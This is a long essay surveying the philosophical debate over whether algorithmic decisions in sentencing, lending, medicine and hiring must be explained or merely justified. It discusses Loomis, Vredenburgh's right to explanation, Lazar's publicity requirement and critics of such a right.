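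In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera draws a stricter conclusion from Jorgensen's work. She argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions is incompatible with negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish people only if they deserve it and no more than they deserve. If so, even fairer or more accurate scores would not be acceptable grounds for punishment.

These arguments also count against some decisions made without algorithms. Parole boards were predicting who was dangerous long before they had software, and they too relied on experience of other offenders. That may be a reason to think the arguments prove too much, or that boards have been treating prisoners unjustly all along. Either way, a board that accepts Jorgensen's conditions needs more than error rates, because it has to know which factors the tool uses and whether people can control them.

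### Loomis and the sentencing of individuals

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered these issues in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

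Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score took account of his sex, and that the use of group data had deprived him of an individualised sentence. The court upheld the sentence. It accepted that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals, and said that using the score as the deciding factor in a sentence would raise a serious constitutional problem. But it allowed judges to consider the score alongside other information, and the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

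The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must include warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores are based on group data, that no study had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that researchers in some studies had questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

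*Loomis* does not settle whether every probability computed by software is only group data. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) uses the case to examine predictions of reoffending, and argues that some of these probabilities are more than bare statistics and can meet a court's standard of proof. By the test of sensitivity, a score that reflected what a defendant had done since his last offence would have a better claim to being more than bare statistics than one that reflected his parents' conduct.

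The court's compromise is unstable. If a judge would impose the same sentence without the score, the score adds nothing to its justification. If the score changes the sentence, then data about other people have changed it, and the judge cannot learn from a warning how much weight to give those data. Judges can avoid this problem only if they have other reasons, specific to the defendant, that are good enough to support the sentence.

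## The view that a decision can be justified without explaining how it was reached

A judge with good enough reasons for a sentence may not need to know what went into the defendant's risk score. Babic and colleagues argue more generally that people can trust an algorithm nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and someone can give acceptable moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They call giving those reasons justification. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021) points out that the usual tools for explaining models don't provide such reasons.

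Babic and colleagues begin with two medical cases. In the first, loosely based on a Stanford project, a neural network uses health records to predict which patients will die within 3 to 12 months. The hospital has to decide whether to tell patients, and knowing how the network made its prediction would not make the news less disruptive to their lives. In the second, a model decides who gets scarce donor organs. The most important question there is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and a description of the calculations does not settle it.

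These cases show that an explanation is not enough to justify a decision, but they are weaker evidence that nobody needs one. Suppose the network predicted a patient's death mainly because her doctor had already referred her to a hospice. The prediction would add nothing to what the doctor knew, and only someone who knew what the prediction was based on could tell that.

A third example has the same limitation. A simple, transparent algorithm for an organ queue weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less, so understanding does not guarantee trust. They would be right to trust it less, and they would know this because they could read the rule. If an opaque model had learned the same rule, the hospital could give good medical reasons for almost every place in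 the queue without discovering the rule.

### What appeal judges review

Babic and colleagues draw their main comparison with American appeal courts. An appeal judge normally accepts the facts that the trial court found and does not substitute her own opinion of a witness for the trial judge's. She asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether his stated reasons are sound. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she doesn't investigate what really moved him, which he may not know himself.

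The same goes for interpreting a statute. A judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands may privately want to protect wetlands, but her interpretation is only as persuasive as the arguments she gives for it.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence of a bribe. A bribe would matter even if the judge had written an excellent opinion, because the losing side was entitled to have someone decide the case on its merits. A network that treats a missing phone number as a sign of fraud is not corrupt, but the applicant it rejects has a similar complaint. Nobody considered the merits of her application, even if the bank can later find reasons on the merits to refuse it.

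A network also produces no written opinion to review. The trial judge at least signed his name to certain reasons, whereas someone else has to write the reasons for a network's output afterward. Babic and colleagues see no problem with this, because they hold that a reason can justify a decision without having influenced it.

### Tom's place in the queue

Their most detailed case is a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th.

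To justify his place, the hospital would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of good health he could expect with those of the other patients. It might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this queue. But they consider one possible defence, which is that the hospital drew lots. Someone who cares about fair procedures might then accept the result. (A fair lottery would produce this exact split about once in 10²⁹ draws, so anyone who saw it would have reason to suspect the lottery.)

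The same queue may therefore be justifiable or not depending on how it came about. Babic and colleagues allow for this, since a justification in their sense can appeal to the process, the outcomes or both. Their claim is narrower than the claim that reasons matter and causes do not. Justifying a queue drawn by lottery still requires someone to know that a lottery was used, though not why each lot fell as it did.

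Another of their examples supports the narrower reading. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be sound if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, someone has to examine how the measure works.

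Babic and colleagues don't think every output needs a justification. They would not require one for each trade in high-frequency finance. They would probably require one when a decision distributes scarce resources such as medical care. For many decisions in between, they would let people apply for one.

### A second model that argues for the first

*All you need is…. justification*, which Savulescu also wrote, with Muralidharan, makes the bolder claim that every good reason for wanting algorithms to be transparent is a reason for wanting them to be justifiable. They imagine a system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for it. The argument may have nothing to do with how the first model reached its recommendation.

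On this view, justifying a decision means helping someone understand why it is correct. A treatment might be correct because it suits the patient's priorities and the evidence supports its expected effects. Citing a reliable source does not count as justification. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because a highly reliable psychiatrist advised against it, the prisoner will still want to know how it could be true that she is dangerous.

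In the main example, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but he would probably lose his appetite and get mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating with his community. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with several facts that make palliative care right for him.

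From an accurate explanation, Susan and Dave would learn that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation. They might then reject the recommendation, and Dave would get the wrong treatment. With the second model, Susan would instead remember how much food matters to Dave. She had typed his background into the notes herself but had overlooked it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu add that the algorithm's track record would not help Susan much. She knows that it is right more often than she is, but she has also rechecked her own reasoning and found nothing wrong. If her reasoning is faultless, the algorithm must be mistaken this time, but if she has missed something, the algorithm is probably right. She can't tell which is the case unless something draws her attention to what she missed.

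The two papers disagree about who should write justifications. Babic and colleagues doubt that a machine should, because facts alone cannot determine which values should take priority. A model could learn what most people approve of, but most people can be wrong, as they were in societies that accepted slavery.

### Fairness, planning, challenge and trust

According to Muralidharan and Savulescu, people usually want transparency for one of four purposes, and justifications serve each at least as well. Fairness is the hardest case. They imagine a bank whose opaque, racist model rejects Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680. The second model's justification is that his score is below 720, but the bank typically rejects similar white applicants only if they score as low as 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who looks at one case at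 a time would not notice the discrimination.

They agree that this is unfair but deny that looking inside the model is the remedy. Past injustice has made race, or a stand-in such as an address, informative about who will repay. They argue that a model that uses race may therefore treat relevantly similar people alike, even if the results are unjust in a broader sense. They propose that auditors check whether the bank's justifications are consistent with one another.

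Without opening the network, an auditor can apply the rule "no loan below 720" to every file and will find white borrowers who got loans with scores of 680. But the justifications have to state rules definite enough to apply to other people. If the second model wrote only that an applicant's "overall circumstances" suggested a high risk, its justifications would never contradict one another.

In a variant of the case, the algorithm uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants but gives 700 as the threshold for everyone in its justifications, and by chance no Indian applicant scores between the two. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the bank's procedure fair because the banker applies the same standard throughout. If an Indian applicant scored 705, the banker would notice that the stated reason did not fit and could approve the loan. This assumes that the banker really decides. They define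 algorithmic decision-making as a process in which a human may reject the recommendation, but a loan officer who signs whatever the model recommends is applying the 710 threshold to Indian applicants.

Their argument about planning relies on the same assumption. Sam cannot change his race, so learning that the model penalises it does not help him. A good credit score and a decent income should persuade a banker who judges applications on their merits. But if the banker defers to the model, Sam may do everything the justification implies and be refused again.

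On this view, a decision can properly be challenged only for failing to meet the relevant standards. Dave has no grounds for complaint, since palliative care is best for him however the model arrived at it. Sam does, because the bank's justifications are inconsistent. But Sam sees only his own letter, so unless an auditor compares it with everyone else's, he would be better placed to complain if he knew that his race had counted against him.

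Muralidharan and Savulescu also think that justifications give people more reason to trust decisions made with an algorithm. They say that making a model transparent doesn't make it more reliable, but that an argument can help, because any defence of a wrong answer must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may catch.

### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, are concerned with whether the rule is justified, and only then with the single case. They want the public to be able to judge an algorithm from an impartial standpoint, for which it needs to know

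- the goals the algorithm serves and the moral limits it respects,
- how the designers turned these into something a computer can measure,
- how well it performs, and on what data they tested it, and
- that the same algorithm applies to everyone.

Their example is a stadium that scans faces at the entrance to keep out terrorists. The vendor declares that turning away an innocent fan is as bad as letting in a terrorist, so it has trained the system to make as few errors in total as possible. It defines fairness as equal rates of each kind of error across races and genders. Once these choices are public, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, and campaigners can object to racial bias in the database of faces.

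The vendor's weighting also implies that the stadium would do best to let everyone in. If 50,000 people attend a match and at most one is a terrorist, a system that stops nobody makes at most one error, while one that wrongly stops one innocent fan in a thousand makes about 50. Anyone can work this out from the published design without knowing how the network compares faces.

Loi and colleagues then argue that an individual decision is justified if it follows from a justified rule. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions. Likewise, if a lending algorithm serves a justifiable goal well enough and the bank applies it consistently, every refusal is justified, even when the applicant would have repaid. Making an exception for one applicant would be like running a lottery for scarce treatment and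 then letting the head physician's son bypass it. A bank that retrains its model should announce the change and give a good reason for it, because two identical applicants might get different answers before and after.

Rawls, however, distinguished gambling, where any result of a fair game is fair, from criminal trials, which aim at a correct result that exists independently of the procedure. An innocent man convicted in a properly conducted trial has still suffered an injustice. Some refusals are similar. If the two defaults in the applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name, the bank cannot justify refusing her by saying that it treats all files alike. Loi and colleagues' argument is stronger when the error is about what someone will freely choose to do, because nobody could always predict that.

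### Norms from outside the system

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer stay closer to the individual case. In the summary given by *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they hold that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that people must be able to justify and contest them. Tajouri and colleagues report that Henin and Le Métayer regard an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to a person. A justification judges the result by a standard from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. (Tajouri and colleagues themselves doubt that a justification always needs an outside norm.)

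Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dialogue about the bank's debt limit. An applicant whose debts exceed 45 percent of her income objects that she has just found a better-paid permanent job. The bank replies that the limit protects borrowers from excessive debt and that it must apply the same standard to everyone. This defends the limit well but does not answer her objection, because her new income may bring her ratio below 45 percent. The norm at least makes clear that the bank should now recalculate the ratio.

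*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This information need not be an explanation. If the model was very uncertain about an applicant, she can challenge the decision for that reason alone. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks four grounds for a challenge. The two strongest are that the decision is wrong about the actual outcome and that the information in the file doesn't support it. Explanations of the model, even combined with human intuition, support only the two weaker grounds, for example that the model errs about some similar case. Other evidence, such as disagreement among equally good models about the applicant, can support a stronger challenge.

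These findings favour Henin and Le Métayer, but how a decision was reached still matters. *Record Sufficiency* notes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded. The applicant with the namesake needs to know that the file contained two defaults, which is a fact about how the bank reached its decision.

### When a reliable model and a persuasive one disagree

Critics object that arguments for a model's answers are superfluous because only the model's reliability justifies relying on it. Muralidharan and Savulescu respond by comparing two algorithms. Algorithm A is right 99 percent of the time but gives no reasons. Algorithm B is right 80 percent of the time, and a second model generates arguments for B's answers. The critics would side with A whenever the two disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the argument for B's answer might contain decisive evidence that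 A is wrong in that case.

That is possible, but it should be rare. Suppose there are only two options and the algorithms err independently. In 1,000 cases,

A is right and B is wrong in 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 198 cases, and B is right and A is wrong in 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8 cases.

They disagree 206 times, and A is right in 198 of these cases, or about 96 percent. Even if their errors are not independent, A is right in at least 95 percent of the disagreements.

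A convincing argument for B would therefore make B the better bet only if it were at least about 25 times as likely to occur when B is right as when B is wrong. Suppose the arguments always convince the user when B is right, and convince the user one time in ten when B is wrong. A user who sided with B whenever convinced would side with B in about 28 of the disagreements and be wrong in 20 of those.

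Some arguments pass this test. If B's argument is that the file contains another patient's blood test, and Susan confirms this, A's general record is no longer a good guide to the case. But she changes her mind because of a fact she has checked, and a one-line note about the blood test would have worked as well as an eloquent argument.

### Convincing arguments for wrong decisions

The chief objection to such justifications is that a fluent writer can defend almost any decision. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, which sounds public-spirited but may hide a wish to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. A model that writes justifications can have the same effect even without such a motive, because its task is to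 argue for whatever decision another model recommends.

The first of Muralidharan and Savulescu's three replies is that a sound argument justifies a decision even if people cannot always distinguish it from an unsound one. This is true, but a hospital has to act on arguments that its staff can only partly assess. Their second reply is that a system can be reliable as well as justifiable, and that a more reliable system will produce fewer wrong decisions to defend. This is also true, but the system's reliability then provides most of the protection.

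The third reply is that people are worse at seeing flaws in their own reasoning than in other people's, which is why scientists have peer review. A second model can point out a user's mistakes, and the user can look for mistakes in the model's argument. But the paper's own example shows how this can fail. Susan's case for chemotherapy contained no false statements, but it left out what food meant to Dave, and she could not find the gap even when she looked for one. If the first model had wrongly recommended chemotherapy and the second had written out Susan's reasoning, she would probably have agreed with all of it.

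Experiments also give reason for caution. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people solve problems with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right, and did not improve their joint performance. These explanations were not moral arguments, but the result is what one would expect if people respond partly to the mere presence of a plausible account.

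It may also help to have the second model argue for the rejected option. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. They answered correctly 60 percent of the time unaided, and 88 percent of the time after reading a debate between two language models that defended opposite answers. Someone who has read a story can verify answers about it, but many questions about what would be best for Dave can't be verified. Still, a model arguing for palliative care would have had good reason to mention the food.

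### Whether Susan knows that the recommendation is right

Some philosophers think that a person who acts on a recommendation needs to know where it came from, even if she has a good argument for it. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) that she can be responsible for her decision only if she has an explanation of the recommendation, often best given in terms of reasons. In *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt applies this to recruiters. A recruiter who has such an explanation and still follows the system's advice not to invite an applicant understands the moral significance of doing so, and others can hold her accountable.

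Muralidharan and Savulescu also attribute a claim about knowledge to this group and to a 2025 paper on doctors by Schmidt, Putora and Fijten. On this view, a doctor who does not know how a system reached its output may have a true and justified belief that the output is right and still not know that it is, because her belief may be unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false. If the algorithm recommends palliative care largely because of Dave's ethnicity, it might have recommended the same for a man of his background who cared nothing about food, so Susan would be right about Dave partly by luck.

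Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that even very reliable algorithms mostly work through proxies. Learning which proxies an algorithm used would seldom show Susan that its recommendation was right, and might lead her to reject good advice. They think her knowledge comes from grasping the facts that make palliative care right for Dave.

Whether this is enough depends on which of those facts Susan can check. She can ask Dave whether he would give up the pleasure of eating to live longer. If he says no, her belief about his priorities rests on his answer, so it no longer matters that the algorithm started from his ethnicity. The choice also depends on how much time chemotherapy would give him. If that estimate comes from the network, Dave cannot confirm it, and a well-written argument that repeats it adds no evidence. For that part of the decision, Susan needs either good evidence that the network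 is accurate for patients like him or some idea of what its estimate is based on.

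## The view that the person affected is owed an account

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) describes a complaint from Washington, D.C. In 2009, to improve its schools, the city introduced IMPACT, a statistical model that scored teachers and helped officials decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

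Her complaint does not depend on the scores being wrong. Even if every dismissed teacher was bad at the job and the city could have written a sound argument for each dismissal, it might still have wronged the teachers by being unable to account to them for what it did. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* calls the underlying idea answerability, meaning that people who are responsible for a decision are also responsible to someone, who may expect them to give reasons. Philosophers who accept this disagree about whom the city had to answer to and what it had to be able to tell them.

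### Planning and pleading a case

Vredenburgh starts from Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The police arrest him without naming a charge, nobody explains the rules of the proceedings, and he is killed a year later. Because he didn't know the rules or the accusation, he could not avoid punishment by obeying the rules or defend himself. Vredenburgh calls what he lacked "informed self-advocacy". It includes having a say in what the rules are, being able to plan around them, and being able to get mistakes put right. Planning depends on being able to correct mistakes, since it makes sense to spend two years building up a credit record only if a clerical error can't wipe it out for good.

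*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly argues that the opacity of even a reliable algorithm can undermine people's autonomy by hiding important ways of affecting its output.

An interest alone does not establish a right. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom a right must protect an important and widespread interest against a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose no greater burden than people could reasonably accept. She limits her claim to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These can include private institutions that distribute goods people need, such as banks.

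She thinks such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. One states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. When the American communications regulator sought comments on repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, asking the public only whether internet providers should treat all data equally would have been useless, because most people needed to know what the rule was for before they could say anything worthwhile about it.

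The other kind explains how to satisfy the rule by describing the world rather than the model. The bank would explain what generally enables people to repay loans, instead of listing which changes to the applicant's file would have reversed the result. Vredenburgh prefers this partly because people can change a proxy without changing what it stands for. For example, a university might build a sports hall to climb a ranking without improving its students' welfare.

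Neither kind of explanation describes how the system produced a particular output, but she argues that people can often correct mistakes without knowing this. Her example is an Australian system, widely known as Robodebt, that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six, when she claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and send her a bill. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their own bills.

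Robodebt applied a short, simple rule, but a neural network may not have one. For such cases, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules, checking that its outputs match the network's, and using it to explain decisions. Rudin says people cannot trust this kind of substitute. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or worse, since people will change their behaviour and be no better off. She also accepts that the only rules that describe some systems may be very abstract and somewhat inaccurate.

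Her answer depends on what the system distributes. If the stakes are high and it distributes harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its requirements. If it distributes benefits people compete for, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves the competitors equally well placed. She treats credit as an entitlement in discussing American law, so the bank would have to find a rule that really fits its network or stop using the network.

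### Kyle Behm's father

A critic could say that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency, although nobody had given either of them an explanation.

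Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known how to interpret a colour. Likewise, an applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know the employer's reason for using the score before she can dispute it.

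Few people have time to study the reasoning of every institution they deal with, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, the state sent people notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which form they had forgotten to sign. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a single applicant could not.

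This addition weakens Vredenburgh's reply about Behm, because evidence might be enough if everyone had an adviser as capable as his father. She can still say that the adviser needs to know the rule, since nobody can tell whether an institution has misapplied a rule they don't know. That supports disclosing rules to someone competent, though not necessarily explaining them to everyone.

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, has a different worry about explanations that tell people what to change. Suppose a child protection agency's algorithm tells a mother that she will get her child back if she stops drinking and moves house. This gives her a way to recover the child, but it also gives the agency power over how she lives, and she can't question the advice because she doesn't know why it would work. Pamuk is also wary of disclosing technical details, which she thinks would mostly empower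 unaccountable experts from private companies. She wants governments to justify whole systems to the public, by standards the public has set through politics.

### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the public. He is concerned with power, especially the power to govern, which means settling and enforcing an institution's norms. He asks whether those who hold power use it for good ends and in the proper way, and whether they have the right to use it at all.

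Lazar objects to the view that justification can replace explanation, because a convincing defence of a decision addresses only the ends the decision serves. A dictator might make excellent decisions and defend every one of them, but his subjects would still have good reason to overthrow him.

Lazar argues that power over other people is in tension with their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves collectively, even when its holders use it well. Procedural rules and democratic authorisation ease the tension, but only if people can tell that officials are following the rules and have been authorised. Lazar calls this condition the publicity requirement. Meeting it requires explanations of how officials reach decisions and who makes them.

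Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. She cannot tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the order gives her no reason to obey, so the town's attempt to grant authority has failed.

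The step from equality to publicity is more doubtful. Lazar holds that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. But a hospital patient who knows nothing about how the waiting list works may be getting the same treatment as everyone else and lack only the assurance that she is. Lazar could defend the weaker view that people subject to great power have a strong claim to that assurance, and most of his conclusions would still follow.

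A surprising consequence of this view is that if an official makes a well-justified decision in an improper way, the person it concerns may have no complaint, while everybody else does, because the official has misused power that belongs to them all. It also follows that officials need not explain every decision, but they must be able to do so on demand, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Where publishing how a system works would help people to cheat, or help an enemy in wartime, officials can explain it in confidence to elected representatives.

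Lazar says that none of this requires a detailed account of a model's technical workings. It does require a good deal of other information:

- which rules the system applies, and what data its builders trained it on
- whether it treats like cases alike
- whether a trivial change to the file, or an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models, would have reversed the result
- how much each factor contributed, where this can be known
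- which people made the important choices, and who authorised them.

Some of these items are administrative records, but the middle three concern the model's behaviour, and someone would have to run experiments to find them out.

Another of Lazar's arguments seems to call for more than a record of who authorised what. He imagines a person who bases every decision on an astrologer's advice and, by chance, does very well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar infers that a community is also less self-governing to the extent that it relies on models even scientists cannot understand. The comparison is weaker for a well-tested network, because the astrologer's client has only been lucky, whereas a community that adopts a network because it has done well in trials acts on a reason it understands.

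Lazar accepts that people may prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a better understood one that works less well. He thinks medicine is special because trials can establish what works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts a new offence, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed one if released. The bank likewise finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the applicant it refused would have.

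Whether a bank governs anyone is less clear. An applicant who can try ten other lenders is hardly governed by any one of them. If all the lenders rely on the same credit score, its maker has something closer to governing power. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about the right she defends, which calls for less personalised explanations where lenders use different scoring models.

### Due consideration

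A teacher who gives an essay the right mark without reading it still seems to have wronged the student. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, object to opaque systems because of a similar kind of failure. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them consideration, both in how they handle evidence and in what they do with it. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, which is a weighty reason against using opaque ones, though stronger reasons can outweigh it.

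One evidential duty concerns accuracy. A bank that relies on a crude score when a much better one is available is careless with facts that matter a great deal to the applicant. This duty can favour an opaque network if it makes fewer errors than the alternatives.

Deciders must also not ignore available evidence, and opacity can itself keep them from using it properly. Suppose the refused applicant tells the loan officer that both her defaults happened while she was in hospital, which her file does not mention. If the officer knows that the defaults added 0.3 to the score of 0.8, she can see that discounting them entirely would lower it to about 0.5. If she has only the 0.8, she can't tell how much the news should matter. She might ignore it, or she might approve a loan that the applicant's other circumstances don't support. Even with an accurate score, then, she may make a worse decision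 than she would have made with a little more information. *Accuracy is not all you need!* makes a related point against people who care only about results. It argues that decision-makers often find it hard to work with a system that gives no explanations, and that an accurate but opaque system can make the final outcomes worse.

Some evidence is morally inadmissible even if it is informative. Perhaps people whose brothers have defaulted are more likely to default, but a bank that refused a woman because of her brother would be holding his conduct against her. To avoid this, the bank has to know what its network relies on. A list of inputs may not be enough, since a permitted input, such as her postcode, can stand in for a forbidden one.

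The practical duties begin with the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. Suppose a loan earns the bank 200 euros if the borrower repays and costs it 800 if she doesn't. A bank that cares only about profit will refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 20 percent, where expected gains and losses are equal (0.8 × 200 = 0.2 × 800). Suppose also that the loan is worth 300 euros to a borrower who repays, and that the bank gives her gain the same weight as its own. Leaving aside the harm that a default does to the borrower, the limit rises to 500/1,300, or about 38 percent. An applicant with a 30 percent risk is refused under the first rule but gets the loan under the second. Whether the bank has considered her interests properly depends on which rule it uses, and people choose that rule and can explain it in full, however opaque the network is.

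Grant and colleagues hold that there are practical duties beyond having a good decision rule, which they call duties of agential consideration. On the most natural reading, someone capable of weighing reasons must weigh those in the applicant's case, and a network does not qualify. A loan officer could do it, but only if she knew enough about the network's score to treat it as one consideration among others.

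One objection is that most people care more about the result than about the attention they receive. Many applicants would prefer a lender that is usually right to one that listens carefully but makes more mistakes. That is a reason to weigh consideration against accuracy, but not to dismiss consideration. The hospital evidence also shows that the two often go together, because considering an applicant means finding out something true about her.

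### Taylor on asking a machine for reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shares many of these aims but doubts that explanations can achieve them. She assumes that people can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. For example, if a window would not have broken had nobody thrown a rock, the throw helps explain why it broke.

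Knowing the difference-maker is enough for some purposes. A woman refused a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history learns what to change. But if she wants to know whether the refusal was fair, she will ask why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth, in which case the lender is entrenching existing inequality. Loan history is the difference-maker in both cases. Taylor thinks the applicant needs the reason behind the decision to tell which is true, as she would if she were questioning a person.

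This leads to three problems. First, it may be impossible to identify what made a difference to a very complex system's output. Second, asking such a system for reasons may not make sense, because people ask for reasons from rational beings. Taylor considers the demand as misplaced as asking a cloud why it rained on her. Third, if institutions had to supply all the information her critical questions call for, they would face more scrutiny than bank managers ever did, so the case for a right would have to be strong enough to justify overhauling whole industries.

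It is also not enough for an explanation to exist in principle. The purpose of requiring one is to let actual people protect themselves, and they cannot use an explanation that only an ideal mind could find.

Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works inside. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny as something women face, not something in the minds of men who hate them. On that account, people can object to what a man does without establishing his motives. Taylor thinks people are right to take the same attitude to any decision-maker whose reasons they can't discover, including a company that keeps its procedures secret.

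Defenders of a right to explanation have a good answer to the point about clouds, because they can put their question to the bank. Vredenburgh asks for the reasons that support a rule, not the motives of whatever applies it, and the bank chose to use the network and base its lending on the output. Taylor replies that companies usually hide their reasons too. But she also says that it would make sense to ask for a secretive company's reasons again if the company became open about them. A right to explanation is meant to bring about that openness.

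Her mortgage example may not require an explanation of the network either. A statistician can use data on borrowers to check whether loan history still predicts repayment among people who are equally well off. If it doesn't, loan history matters only as a sign of wealth, and the lender has no good reason to use it.

Taylor's argument is stronger if the bank counts a factor only because it proved useful in the network's predictions. The bank can then tell an applicant who asks why only that the factor predicts default, which is little more than she would learn from statistics on outcomes.

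Outcomes, however, are facts about groups. If the two defaults in the applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name, the bank's overall figures may still look excellent, and she could not learn from them that she has been treated unjustly. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well attention to outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and leaves this for a more developed proposal. American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, combines the two approaches. When hiring statistics show a suspicious pattern, the employer must justify its practice.

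### Karlan and Kugelberg against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They distinguish several versions of the right. One is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Another rests on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify themselves by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defends a view of this kind, on which deciders must give people reasons for a system's design and operation and may face sanctions if the reasons are inadequate. A third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system, which is closer to what Lazar wants.

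They argue that any of these rights would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what matters. The loan case shows how each objection could arise. If the bank publishes its debt limit and lets people correct their files and appeal, an applicant may get everything she needs without a further right to an explanation. If she wants to know exactly how the network arrived at 0.8, nobody can tell her. If she suspects discrimination, a letter about her own case will reveal much less than a comparison of thousands of cases.

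Vredenburgh would say that a bank that publishes its rule is honouring the right rather than making it unnecessary. She also thinks explanations and appeals belong together, because people can't use an appeal unless they know whether they have grounds for one. The objection that explanation is impossible defeats only a right to a complete explanation, which neither she nor Lazar demands. The objection that other methods work better is harder to answer, and its strength depends on what the explanation is for. Statistics are better for detecting discrimination, but an applicant can't learn from them how to qualify next year.

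Disclosure might also improve the institution. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that having to reveal proxies and procedures gives organisations an incentive to understand and check their own systems. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that compulsory audits would do this more directly.

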